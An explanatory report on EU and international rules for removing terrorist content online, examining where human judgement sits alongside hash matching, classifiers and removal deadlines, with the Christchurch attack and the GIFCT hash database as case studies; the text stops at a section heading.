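# Human responsibility and automated removal in the moderation of terrorist content online

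## What is terrorist content, and what counts as automated removal?

Terrorist content is material that incites, solicits, threatens or gives instructions for acts of terrorism, such as a recruitment video or a bomb-making manual. Platforms, which are services that store and show what their users post, such as social networks, video sites and file-sharing services, may remove it because an authority has asked or because their own rules forbid it. This is part of content moderation, the way platforms enforce rules about what may stay up. Large platforms receive far more posts than their staff can review, so software does much of the searching and makes some of the decisions. Governments have also pressed for speed, in some cases for removal within an hour, which leaves even less time for a person to review an item first. Human rights bodies, counter-terrorism researchers and platform oversight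 bodies mostly hold that people must keep some part of the decision, but they disagree about which part.

### The definition and its exemptions

No international treaty deals specifically with terrorist content online. The European Union does have a binding definition, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online (the 2021 EU regulation, for short), which has applied since June 2022. Article 2(7) covers five kinds of material:

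- material that incites terrorist offences by advocating them, directly or indirectly (for instance by glorifying terrorist acts), and so creates a danger that someone will commit one;
- material that solicits people to commit a terrorist offence or contribute to one;
- material that solicits people to take part in the activities of a terrorist group;
- instructions on making or using explosives, firearms, other weapons or dangerous substances, or on other specific methods, for the purpose of committing a terrorist offence;
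- threats to commit a terrorist offence.

The EU's 2017 directive on combating terrorism defines the offences. It lists serious acts, from attacks on people's lives to interference with information systems, that become terrorist offences when the perpetrator aims to seriously intimidate a population, to force a government or international organisation to do or not do something, or to seriously destabilise or destroy the basic structures of a country or international organisation.

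The regulation covers only public posts. It does not cover email, private messages, or posts in groups where a person decides whom to let in.

Article 1(3) excludes material disseminated for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism, including material that expresses polemical or controversial views in public debate. Under the article, "An assessment shall determine the true purpose of that dissemination", but it does not specify who or what must make the assessment. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the European Parliament and Council say authorities and platforms should consider the nature and wording of the statements, their context, and their potential to lead to harm. Whether the material comes from a group on the EU's terrorism sanctions list is also an important factor.

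Suppose an armed group on that list films its fighters executing a prisoner and posts the video with a call for others to do the same. That is terrorist content on almost any reading. A news channel then runs the same footage in a report on the killing. Its purpose is journalistic, so the exemption applies, and because the channel has editorial responsibility, whoever considers removal should also take press standards into account. A war crimes archive then uploads the video uncut so that investigators can identify the killers. The archive's position is slightly less clear, because Article 1(3) contains no exemption for preserving evidence as such. It would have to rely on the exemption for research or for countering terrorism, and would probably succeed. All three posts contain the same footage but differ in who posted it, what they wrote around it and why, and a tool that analyses only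 the footage has none of that information.

The poster's label does not settle the matter either. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 experts about the regulation, mostly in the second half of 2024, and published the results in January 2026. One official described a video that would clearly have been terrorist content, except that a university had shared it for teaching. Other officials pointed to outlets that belong to terrorist organisations and exist to spread their propaganda, and some interviewees described people passing off terrorist material as journalism or education to avoid removal. The officials had met few such cases. An outside expert attributed this to the authorities' limited capacity, which leads them to go after obvious propaganda first. Some officials told FRA that they can treat anything made by or promoting a listed group, such as Daesh or al-Qaeda,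 as automatically meeting the definition. This shortcut is quick and usually right, but it would catch the archive's upload if nobody asked about its purpose.

Most of FRA's interviewees, including a majority of the officials who apply the definition, wanted it to be clearer, though FRA does not present its sample as representative and some large platforms refused to take part. Interviewees had the most trouble with glorification. Whether a post glorifies an attack depends on what its author meant by it. The 2017 directive defines its offences for criminal trials, in which a court hears evidence about the defendant's intent, but a moderator usually has only a post and a username. Some experts from civil society and academia suggested a much narrower definition, limited to material that should come down whatever the context, such as footage of beheadings. Software could apply that rule far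 more easily, but it would remove news reports and archive copies along with the propaganda, so the exemption for those uses would be lost.

The definition may change, because in February 2026 the European Commission (2026) promised to consider revising the regulation after an evaluation. InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia's European documentation service, dates that evaluation to 26 November 2026.

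### Four steps and five arrangements

Moderating an item takes up to four steps: detection, decision, removal and appeal. Detection happens when a user reports the item or software flags it, either by matching its digital fingerprint with those of known items or by estimating how likely it is to break a rule. The second step is to decide whether the item breaks the law or the platform's rules. Removal means deleting the item or blocking access to it. On appeal, the user who posted it objects and the platform reviews the decision.

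Software can carry out any of the four steps, so "automated removal" can mean several things. A system that spots a video and places it in a reviewer's queue automates only detection. Automating only the removal step is also fairly harmless, because if an official has already judged a post to be terrorist content, it hardly matters whether an employee or a script deletes it. The argument is about automating the decision, and human rights bodies worry about cases where software decides and the item disappears before anyone has looked at it.

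Platforms can combine people and software in many ways, but five arrangements cover most of the range.

| Arrangement | Who decides on removal | Step at which a person enters |
|---|---|---|
| Manual moderation | A person, on items that users or staff have found | Detection |
| Prior human review | A person, on items that software has flagged | Decision |
| Automated removal with routine later review | Software | Removal: a person checks the item once it is down |
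| Automated removal with review on appeal | Software | Appeal, if the user makes one |
| Full automation | Software, which also handles any appeal | None |

Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that helps companies deal with terrorist activity on their services, advises that human review is "usually necessary" before a final decision on content identified by automated tools or user reports (*2d. Assignment of and review by human moderators*, 2023). Under its guidance, moderators should know the rules that apply to the platform, be able to tell prohibited material from protected expression, and understand the alternatives to removal. The word "usually" allows exceptions, but the guidance does not specify which items can be decided without human review.

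In both routine later review and review on appeal, a person checks the removal after the item has gone. With routine review the company looks for its own mistakes, but with review on appeal a mistake stays in place unless the user notices the removal, learns the reason and complains. News footage may well have lost its value by then. FRA found that people have little incentive to go to court over a removal, partly because posts about current events date quickly.

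Full automation can happen in practice. FRA found that platforms' complaint systems may rely on automated tools without effective human oversight, though it did not estimate how often this happens. Under such a system, a user can lose a post and then the appeal without any person having seen either.

Human oversight here means people setting, testing, auditing and correcting a system. It can accompany any of these arrangements, including full automation. An engineer who checks a sample of last month's removals and adjusts a threshold is overseeing the system, but has made no decision about the archive's video. A company's or legislator's promise of human oversight therefore does not guarantee that a person will judge any particular item. One platform can also use several arrangements at once, for example deleting exact copies of known propaganda automatically while sending unfamiliar videos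 to a reviewer.

### Three routes to removal

How much a person has to do with a removal also depends on what set it off. In the EU there are three routes.

A removal order is a binding instruction from a national authority that requires a platform to delete an item, or block it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. The authority must give the exact web address and explain why the item is terrorist content, citing the relevant part of Article 2(7). The platform can ask for clarification if the order contains manifest errors or too little information, but if it disagrees with the order, it must comply first and contest it afterwards. Staff at one company told FRA that they always take the item down and then review it; another company removes it within minutes. The platform's part can therefore be close to automatic. A person is still behind the decision, because the authority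 has assessed the item and, as FRA puts it, assumes responsibility for potential errors. Most of the officials FRA interviewed called human assessment indispensable to that work and did not think automated tools could replace it.

A referral is a non-binding notice in which a national authority, or the EU police agency Europol, tells a platform about an item that may be terrorist content. The platform checks the item against its own terms and conditions and is responsible for any decision to remove it. Officials like referrals because they involve less paperwork (they need no statement of reasons) and because platforms generally respond within a day. However, referrals carry none of the safeguards that the 2021 EU regulation attaches to removal orders, and some of FRA's interviewees suspected that platforms comply without a meaningful assessment because they want to avoid receiving an order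 next. If so, neither the official nor the platform has really decided whether the item should be removed.

Referrals outnumber removal orders by roughly 55 to one. In its evaluation, the Commission reported just over 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, compared with almost 190,000 referrals, according to the Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism*. According to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026), Germany's federal police issued 245 orders in 2025, about half the number for 2024, while their referrals rose rapidly. The Irish police issued only one order that year, their first, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

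Platforms remove most terrorist content under their own rules, after finding it themselves and without any authority's involvement. Experts from platforms and civil society told FRA that companies remove much more this way, and much faster, than authorities could ever flag. Some of those experts have an interest in making the companies look good, but the claim is easy to believe, given that Europe's authorities made only about 190,000 referrals in more than three years. The exact share removed this way is not available because platforms define terrorist content differently in their transparency reports, and many do not separate what they found themselves from what an authority flagged.

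The legal definition constrains removals least when platforms enforce their own rules. Those rules can be broader than Article 2(7), and a platform can remove a post that breaks them even if the post creates no danger of an attack. Platforms that an authority has found to be exposed to terrorist content have extra duties, including safeguards for any technical tools they use, but they still choose which measures to take. *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, Albus's chapter on the regulation, argues that the EU pushed companies to do more against terrorist content while its member states chose to remain ignorant of how they do it. Albus also thinks the regulation underestimates how complex it is to judge whether a text, image or video is terrorist content. The two criticisms are connected, because these difficult judgements are mostly made where outsiders can see least, and often by software.

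### Child sexual abuse images and hate speech

Terrorist content sits between two other kinds of harmful material, and comparing them helps to show what a person is needed for.

Images of child sexual abuse are unlawful in almost any context, so a newspaper cannot print one to illustrate a story and an archive cannot publish one as evidence. Once a competent person has confirmed that an image shows abuse, that judgement holds for practically every later copy, whoever posts it, and software that finds and deletes the copies is only repeating that person's decision. New images still call for judgement, for instance about a person's age. EU legislators have accordingly been willing to let companies search for this material. A temporary exception to the privacy rules for electronic communications lapsed in April 2026, and legislators restored it in July so that companies could continue voluntarily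 detecting, reporting and removing the material until April 2028 (Bicer, 2026, *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection*). The execution video is different because a person's judgement of the armed group's post does not settle whether the news channel's post of the same video should be removed.

A library of known items is of limited help in identifying hate speech, because the same slur can be an attack, a quotation in a complaint about an attack, or a joke among the people it usually targets. The line between hate speech and terrorist content is also blurred. Officials told FRA that antisemitic posts from right-wing extremists are hard to classify, and that some countries find it easier to deal with right-wing material under laws on discrimination or extremism. More than half of the officials found non-jihadist material harder to assess in general, because much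 of it consists of memes and in-jokes. This may partly explain why about 84% of the removal orders sent through Europol's system up to March 2025 concerned jihadist material and only about 13% concerned right-wing material. The threat from jihadist attacks and the reliance on lists of known groups also matter.

Terrorist content varies in how much judgement it needs. An official video with a listed group's logo, reposted without comment by an anonymous account, is close to the case where one human decision can cover many copies. An ironic meme about a past attack may need someone who knows the language, the subculture and that week's news. A company that uses the same software on both can put a person at any of the four steps and truthfully report that humans are involved in its moderation. Someone whose archive was deleted would learn very little from that report, and it leaves open which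 step a person must be responsible for and what that responsibility requires.

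## What have governments asked platforms to do?

Since 2015, governments have asked platforms to remove terrorist content faster, to find it without waiting for a report, and to stop removed items from coming back. These demands leave different amounts of room for human decisions. A platform with an hour to act on an official's notice can have someone look at the post first, if it has staff on duty. A platform that has to find propaganda among everything its users upload needs software to search for it, but a person can still decide whether to remove what the software finds. Blocking copies as they are uploaded leaves no time for a person to review them, so the only human decision is the earlier one about the original.

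### From requests to automation, 2015 to 2017

The EU began by referring individual items to platforms. In July 2015 Europol opened its Internet Referral Unit, whose staff looked for propaganda from al-Qaeda and Islamic State (also called Daesh) and referred it to companies. In its first year the unit processed over 11,000 messages on 31 platforms in eight languages, and the companies removed 91.4% of the content, according to Europol. The unit concentrated on propaganda that prominent accounts were spreading after major attacks, such as those in Paris and Brussels. It wanted to act while the material was still spreading rapidly, but it set no deadline and did not ask companies to automate anything.

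The removal rate shows that companies usually agreed with Europol, or at least complied, but not that the material was illegal, because the unit also referred posts that only broke a platform's terms of service. *EU Internet Forum and content removal*, a written question from the European Parliament to the Commission, includes a request for the precise proportion that was illegal. By October 2016 the unit had made 15,421 requests and the removal rate had fallen to 88.9%, according to Statewatch (2017), a civil liberties group.

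Plans to stop material from returning began almost as early. In December 2015 the Commission and several companies launched the EU Internet Forum, a voluntary body, and the industry started work on a Joint Referral Platform. The platform was supposed to prevent people from uploading material to other sites once one site had removed it, according to the blog post *Terrorist material online further successful removal requests by Europol* (2016).

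The Obama administration advocated automated detection and removal of extremist videos and images, according to VOX-Pol's *Internet Intermediaries, Human Rights, and Extremist Content*, an extract from a Council of Europe study by Wolfgang Schulz and colleagues. "Extremist" is a much looser word than "terrorist", and Facebook and YouTube adopted automated filtering for such videos without publishing their criteria for calling a video extremist. Schulz and colleagues object that, through such requests, a government can get companies to restrict speech that it could not lawfully restrict itself.

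In June 2017, the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government, said it expected industry to develop better tools for automatically detecting and removing content that incites terrorism. It added that legislation could follow if necessary.

On 20 September 2017, British Prime Minister Theresa May, French President Emmanuel Macron and Italian Prime Minister Paolo Gentiloni hosted a meeting on terrorist content online at the United Nations. It was the first at which leaders and technology executives of that rank had addressed the organisation on the subject, according to the United Nations' *CTED-initiated process results in High-Level meeting*. The average lifetime of Islamic State propaganda online had fallen from six days to 36 hours in the first half of that year, which May, in *PM speech at UNGA*, called "still 36 hours too long". She wanted companies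 to detect and remove links to new material within one to two hours, automate both steps, develop technology to prevent such material from being uploaded, and stop old propaganda from returning.

The call for platforms to remove terrorist content within a few hours was formally a request. However, *Leaders to tech firms at UN* (Peltz, 2017) reported that May and Macron had both suggested their countries might impose liability and fines on companies that did too little. Kent Walker of Google answered that removing all such content that quickly was an enormous technological and scientific challenge, and conceded that YouTube did not always get its removals right. Google had nevertheless joined Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter in founding the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in June 2017, partly to share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of files that members had removed.

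### The one-hour recommendation of March 2018

In February 2018 the British government unveiled software meant to detect Islamic State videos before they reached the web, as the Gazette's *Islamic State supporters used 400 online platforms last year study reveals* reported. On 1 March the Commission set out its own expectations in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2018/334 on measures to effectively tackle illegal content online* (2018), which was not binding. It made all three demands:

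- platforms should assess referrals and, where appropriate, remove the content within one hour of receiving them, as a general rule;
- they should take proactive measures, including automated ones, to detect and remove terrorist content;
- they should immediately prevent users from posting removed content again.

Its definition of terrorist content, which differed from the one in the 2021 EU regulation, covered any material whose dissemination was a terrorist offence under EU or national law, including relevant material from groups on EU or UN lists. It had no exemption for journalism or research.

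The Commission's one-hour limit was much less demanding than May's similar target because it ran from when an official reported the material to the platform, rather than from when someone posted it. Someone at the company could read a referral and still meet the Commission's deadline. Meeting May's target reliably would require software, because in many cases nobody at the company would yet know that the post existed.

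The Commission recommended human oversight and checks of automated decisions where appropriate, and in any event wherever a platform had to assess the context in detail to know whether something was illegal. It considered proactive measures suitable for material already found to be illegal, or material for which context was not essential. That division is sensible, but a company has to sort its uploads into the two groups before it can apply it, which is hard with footage that both propagandists and news channels post. The Commission also accepted that a platform need not tell users about a removal, or about their right to contest it, when the content was manifestly illegal and related to serious crimes that threatened life or safety. If a tool mistook a news report for obvious propaganda, the platform might therefore never tell the journalist that it had removed the report.

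Six months later the European Commission published the results in its *Impact Assessment* (2018), which accompanied its proposal for a binding law. Most companies, large and small, were failing to remove referred content within an hour, although one had raised the share it removed in that time from 0% to 66% and another from 8% to 52%. Five companies reported removing content within an hour through proactive measures, and three of them could do it within a minute. The Commission also found that referrals alone were too slow and too few, because officials might take hours or days to find an item on a platform.

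The share of Europol's referrals that went to micro, small and unregistered companies rose from 7% in 2015 to 68% by 2018. The four largest participants were removing between 96% and 100% of what Europol referred to them, but the overall removal rate fell from 89% in the last quarter of 2017 to 61% in the first quarter of 2018. A file-sharing site with a handful of employees cannot easily have someone on duty all night to read referrals, so a one-hour rule gives it a reason to automate, to buy moderation from someone else, or to remove content first and review it in the morning.

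### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people and broadcasting the attack live on Facebook. According to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the company's account of its response, fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, and none reported it. The first report from a user came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after it had ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

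Facebook would have easily met the Commission's recommendation, since it acted well within an hour of being notified. But before anyone alerted the company, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload, using a hash of the original, so up to 300,000 reached the site before being removed. Some people had filmed their screens or otherwise altered the video, which made matching harder, so Facebook added tools that compared the sound. It eventually shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies through GIFCT.

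No company could have had a person review each of those uploads. The attack was therefore a strong argument for automatically blocking known copies, and a weaker one for deadlines that start when a platform receives a notice.

Two months later, on 15 May, Macron and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, led the adoption of the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call*. The Call sets no deadline in hours. Companies promised measures to prevent the upload of "terrorist and violent extremist content", a phrase the signatories did not define, and to remove it immediately and permanently. They also promised to limit the risk from livestreaming, including by identifying broadcasts for review in real time. Governments and companies agreed to speed up research into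 technical ways to prevent uploads and remove content immediately.

Large platforms cannot prevent uploads without software, though the signatories did not write that software should make the decisions. They called for users to have an efficient way to appeal decisions, including refused uploads, and for all measures to be consistent with human rights. Australia had already gone beyond voluntary commitments in April 2019, when its parliament made it a crime for platforms to fail to expeditiously remove "abhorrent violent material", such as a terrorist's own recording of an attack.

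### France's bill of 2020

French law already let an administrative authority ask a publisher or host to remove certain terrorist material, with internet providers blocking access if the material was not removed within 24 hours. In 2020 legislators tried to cut this deadline to one hour through a bill known as the Avia law, the Constitutional Council noted in its review. The bill would also have given large social networks and search engines 24 hours to remove "clearly illegal" hateful content after a notification, according to the Library of Congress (2020). The council struck down both deadlines, and Macron signed the remaining provisions on 24 June. The justice minister said the government would consider reworking the law, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

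Both deadlines began with a notice, so neither required automation, but they would have put different pressures on a platform. A one-hour notice came from an authority that had already judged the item, so the platform had little left to decide. Under the 24-hour deadline for hate speech, ordinary users could send very large numbers of notices, and the platform had to decide for itself which were right. If it received a hundred thousand, it might not have been able to read them all in time.

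### New demands in 2026

The EU made its own one-hour rule binding in the 2021 regulation. *ProtectEU* (2026), the European Commission's counter-terrorism agenda of 26 February, also urges platforms to strengthen their monitoring so that they detect terrorist content and remove it swiftly. It announces that Europol will build a European database of hashes, which authorities and platforms could use to flag, match and remove terrorist and violent extremist content across services. The database will include items that platforms removed under the 2021 regulation. Europol will also work with the Commission on better AI-assisted detection, and the Commission plans an EU framework for responding online in the hours after an attack.

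The Commission set no new deadline, and most of this depends on voluntary cooperation, but the database could matter more than another deadline. If an official wrongly classifies a video, a removal order affects only the copies at the web addresses it lists. A shared hash could lead every participating platform to remove the video, including copies that a newsroom or an archive posts later. The Commission promised to respect fundamental rights but did not explain how someone could get an item removed from the database.

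National authorities had issued 2,032 removal orders and more than 97,900 referrals by December 2025. Referrals nearly doubled over the next ten months or so, if the Commission counted its October 2026 totals in the same way.

In June 2025 the British regulator Ofcom proposed that some services use hash matching to find terrorist content. In February 2026 India gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after a court or government order, under a rule that covers much more than terrorism.

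The table sorts the main demands by what they would require of a platform.

| Demand | Speed | Find content unprompted | Stop it returning | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europol referrals, from 2015 | While material is "viral"; no deadline | No | No | Not requested |
| Obama administration | No stated deadline | Yes | Not specified | Requested outright |
| European Council, June 2017 | No deadline | Yes | Not specified | Requested outright |
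| May, September 2017 | One to two hours from posting | Yes | Yes | Requested outright |
| Commission recommendation, March 2018 | One hour from referral | Yes | Yes | Requested, with human oversight where context matters |
| Christchurch Call, May 2019 | Immediate | Yes | Yes | Needed in practice to prevent uploads |
| French deadlines, 2020 | One hour from an authority's notice; 24 hours for hateful content | No | No | Not requested, but hard to avoid at scale |
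| ProtectEU, February 2026 | "Swiftly" | Yes | Yes, through shared hashes | Requested for matching and detection |

### American pressure to remove less

The US government once encouraged automated removal, but since 2025 it has opposed government pressure on platforms to remove content. On his first day back in office, President Donald Trump signed an order against what he called federal censorship, meaning official pressure on platforms to remove lawful speech. In Munich in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance accused European governments of suppressing opinions they disliked. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's platform rules, from entering the country.

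Most of this criticism concerns hate speech, disinformation and political opinion. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relaxed its rules in January 2025, it conceded that its automated systems had removed too much but said it would keep using them for the most serious violations, including terrorism. A platform can therefore satisfy both Washington on political speech and Brussels on execution videos. Their demands conflict more over borderline posts, such as praise for an armed group that also runs a political party. Critics with quite different politics also complain about removals of such posts. Clio and the Contemporary's *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation* (2026), a historical essay, traces Meta's removal of legitimate speech about Middle Eastern conflicts to tools that platforms built under government pressure after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

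### Why governments want speed

The argument for fast removal is based on how propaganda spreads. Supporters of a group often set up accounts before a release so that they can post it everywhere at once. People who follow the links can download the material and repost it on services that the first platform does not control. Removing the original on the first morning may therefore prevent hundreds of later removals. After two days, removal does little because the people who wanted the material already have it. May argued that terrorist groups were distributing material more quickly in response to faster removals, so platforms that did not keep getting faster would fall behind.

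Governments also fear imitation. The Christchurch Call described the attack as designed to go viral, and if a killer wants an audience, removing the video denies him part of what he killed for. It also spares victims' families from seeing their relatives' deaths passed around. Imitators can learn methods as well as seek fame. May said that Islamic State publications available online had explained how to use a vehicle against pedestrians, and she listed such attacks in London, Nice, Barcelona and Berlin. Her list included the attack at Finsbury Park, whose perpetrator was targeting Muslims, so a shared method does not prove that an attacker had read the instructions, though they can be dangerous even if only some attackers read them.

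The last reason is that the path from propaganda to violence may be getting shorter. Someone who plans to use a car or a kitchen knife needs no training camp or supplier and few accomplices, so the police have little to intercept. According to the Commission, lone attackers and small cells carried out most recent attacks in the EU, and almost a third of terrorism suspects in 2024 were under 20, the youngest aged 12. If a teenager can go from watching videos to attacking someone with hardly any preparation, acting against the videos is one of the few ways to intervene.

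Every member state that answered the Commission's questionnaire in 2018 warned that companies' removals could interfere with investigations, since a suspect's posts may be evidence and a group's propaganda reveals its methods. The states wanted platforms to preserve the material they removed. Preservation makes fast removal easier to defend, but it does not help the public see a news report that platforms removed along with the propaganda.

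### Does the first hour matter most?

In its March 2018 recommendation, the Commission stated that terrorist content is typically most harmful in the first hour after it appears, but gave no source. That September it cited figures showing that people shared a third of all links to Islamic State propaganda within an hour of its release and three quarters within four hours. The figures came from analysts at the British Home Office, so the British government, which had called for removal within one to two hours, also produced the main evidence for that time limit. This is no reason to dismiss the figures, but independent confirmation would have been useful.

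Taken at face value, the figures show that sharing was heaviest in the first hour, with about 33% of the total, compared with an average of about 14% in each of the next three hours. Two thirds of the sharing came after the first hour, so removal after two hours would still have done some good. The figures support acting within hours rather than days, but they do not establish 60 minutes as a threshold. A deadline that starts with an official's notice may also begin long after the first hour has passed.

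Links to terrorist material may also reach few readers. *Who disseminates Rumiyah* (Grinnell, Macdonald and colleagues, 2018) followed nine issues of Islamic State's online magazine on Twitter between November 2016 and October 2017. It focused on 1,409 accounts that had posted their own links to other sites carrying the magazine or commentary on it. Twitter had suspended 71% of these accounts by the end of the study, and nearly all the suspended accounts were sympathetic to the magazine. About half of them were less than a day old, more than half had no followers, and almost 90% got no retweets of their first post. The researchers concluded that these throwaway accounts had little impact.

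This could support the case for speed or weaken it. Perhaps the accounts reached few people because Twitter was suspending them quickly, in which case fast removal was working. Or perhaps nobody was following them anyway, and the burst of links in the first hour reflects how supporters post more than how many people read the magazine. Grinnell and colleagues did not record when each suspension happened or how many people opened the links, so we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Automated posting adds to the doubt. In *A Study of Outlinks Contained in Tweets Mentioning Rumiyah*, another study of the magazine on Twitter, almost a third of the tweets came from a single botnet, a network of automated accounts. Another third or so linked to news coverage. Some of that coverage amplified the magazine's message, but a platform could not have removed it without removing journalism.

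The Christchurch attack is better evidence for fast removal, but it shows that platforms have to remove video of a live attack within minutes to prevent copying. The original video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, and at least one copy was already elsewhere online. Even a one-hour limit counted from the moment of posting would have allowed the copying to begin.

Imitation can take much longer. The man who murdered ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022 wrote that the Christchurch livestream had started everything for him, and by his own account he came across it more than a year after the attack. He broadcast his own attack on the video service Twitch, which cut the stream within two minutes of the first shots, but copies spread on other sites. His case supports the governments' fear of imitation. It also suggests that keeping known videos from being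 reposted, on small sites as well as large ones, matters at least as much as removing the first upload quickly.

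## How do the tools work, and how often are they wrong?

Platforms use three main kinds of software to find terrorist content. Hash matching finds copies of items that someone has already judged. Classifiers estimate how likely a new item is to break a rule. Large language models, the newest of the three, can apply a written policy to a post. The tools use different information about a post and depend on different decisions that people made beforehand, so they make different mistakes.

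### Hash matching

A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file to identify it. To keep a known execution video from being uploaded again, a platform adds the video's hash to a list and checks the hash of each new upload against that list. Companies can share these lists without sending each other the footage or any details of the people who posted it.

A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies. Any change to the file, however small, produces a completely different hash, so altered copies escape. Companies have therefore tended to rely on perceptual hashes, according to Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells, in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when a picture changes in ways that a viewer would hardly notice. Kramer (2022), in *The terrorism database big platforms rely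 on*, quotes GIFCT's description of how companies make one:

1. The software converts the image to black and white and resizes it, so that all images have the same format.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, a procedure that describes the image as a mixture of light and dark patterns, some broad and some fine.
3. It turns the result into a hash.

The software then compares this hash with those on the list, and treats two images as the same if their hashes are closer than a threshold someone has chosen. A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but also more pictures that merely look alike. Facebook missed some altered copies of the Christchurch video. In a report with the British Home Office, GIFCT found that extremist material also remains available on file-sharing services that use hash matching.

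Accidental matches are very unlikely with cryptographic hashes but more of a concern with perceptual ones. Macdonald and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit perceptual hashing to get an innocent image, such as a company's logo, blocked.

*Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes matching as a way to check whether a system has encountered an item before. A correct match can still lead a platform to remove a lawful news report, because the hash contains no information about who posted the footage or why.

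The human decision in hash matching comes early, when someone judges the original and puts its hash on the list. Macdonald and colleagues quote the researcher Tarleton Gillespie, who wrote in 2020 that most of what platforms identified automatically was copies of content that a human moderator had already reviewed. That earlier review is reassuring about the original, but it doesn't show whether a copy later posted by a journalist or an archive should be removed.

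Tech Against Terrorism notes that hash databases of terrorist content are small compared with those of child sexual abuse material, which often contain millions of hashes. It attributes the difference partly to how much terrorist content varies and depends on context.

### The shared database

The best-known list is the one that GIFCT runs for its member companies. According to GIFCT (2025), it contained about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, representing about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts from PDF files. Each item has between five and six hashes on average, presumably because members add slightly different versions and use more than one hashing method. The number of distinct items grew by 38,000 in a year, but the total number of hashes fell slightly because members also deleted some.

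GIFCT had 33 members at that point. Seven more joined in 2025, including TikTok and the AI company Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Some members do not use the database. At the end of 2024, about two dozen services and companies, including Facebook, YouTube, X, Dropbox and Zoom, had connected to it or were connecting.

GIFCT sets the criteria for what members may add. At first they could add only images and videos from groups on the UN sanctions list that covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT extended the criteria to recordings that attackers make of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda in other formats. It now also accepts links to such material. The criteria are meant to capture severe material that members largely agree about, even though their own definitions of terrorism differ. The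 criteria do not follow the definition in the 2021 EU regulation.

Members can label a hash to explain why they added it. About 91% of hashes had a label for the type of behaviour:

| Label | Share of hashes with a behavioural label |
|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.9% |
| Graphic violence from attacks | 16.7% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 5.3% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 2.1% |

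Three quarters of these labels are for glorification, the part of the EU definition that FRA's interviewees found hardest to apply. The criteria also consider who produced an item, which reduces this difficulty, because a video from Islamic State's own media office needs less interpretation than a stranger's remark about an attack. But a label that depends on the producer's purpose is weak evidence about someone who reposts the item for a different purpose.

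About 13% of hashes also had a label for a particular attack. Of those, 31%, or roughly 90,000, concerned the Christchurch attack, more than five years after it happened. The 2022 murder of a man in Udaipur, India, which the killers filmed, accounted for even more.

Adding a hash to the database does not itself remove content, because each member company decides what to do when an upload matches it. One company might delete the post immediately, with no human review, while another might send it to a reviewer first.

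Members can record whether they agree with an entry, which is one of the main checks on quality. By the end of 2024, other members had given such feedback on about 2% of hashes, and nearly all of it was in agreement. Nothing suggests that these hashes were a random sample, so the high rate of agreement may not hold for the rest. GIFCT was trying to find out what keeps members from taking part, and its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* made recommendations on accuracy and transparency that GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025.

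Old entries are difficult to check. After a certain period, companies delete the material they have removed, partly to comply with privacy law. A member may then withdraw the hashes but does not have to. If it leaves them in, other companies can keep matching uploads against an item that the contributor can no longer re-examine. GIFCT says that nobody can turn a hash back into the original, though Macdonald and colleagues are less confident about this for perceptual hashes. Only members can access the database, so a newsroom or an archive cannot check whether its footage is there.

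### Classifiers and their thresholds

Hash matching can only find material that someone has already added to a list, so platforms use classifiers to find new material. Developers decide what the classifier should predict, such as whether a post supports Islamic State, then collect example posts and have people label each one. They train the model on most of the examples, so that it picks up features that distinguish supportive posts from others, and test it on the rest. The classifier then gives each new post a score. Facebook has used one that scores how likely a post is to break its counter-terrorism rules by signalling support for Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

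Someone has to set the thresholds that determine what happens to a post with a given score. A platform could delete everything above 0.99, send everything between 0.7 and 0.99 to a reviewer and leave the rest alone. Lowering a threshold catches more terrorist content but also wrongly flags more lawful posts, so the developers have to decide how many lawful posts they are willing to flag to catch one more piece of propaganda. That is a decision about free expression and public safety, and it affects far more posts than any single reviewer does.

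Developers can give a classifier captions or information about the account as well as the footage. Even then, Macdonald and colleagues found, classifiers have difficulty with irony, sarcasm and intention, and intention is central to most definitions of terrorist content. Classifiers also reflect the period their training examples come from, which is a problem when groups change their slogans and symbols, and they perform poorly on dialects that the examples hardly cover.

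Shenkman and colleagues think such models can work well for objective features, such as blood, nudity or a particular object. A classifier can probably learn to recognise a group's flag, but it is much harder for it to learn whether the person showing the flag is recruiting or reporting. A model may also learn prejudice from its training examples, for instance if developers draw on news coverage that associates terrorism with one religion or ethnic group.

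According to a study by Macdonald and colleagues from about 2023, most classifiers only flag items for people to review. This greatly affects how many errors are acceptable.

### Why a very accurate tool can be mostly wrong

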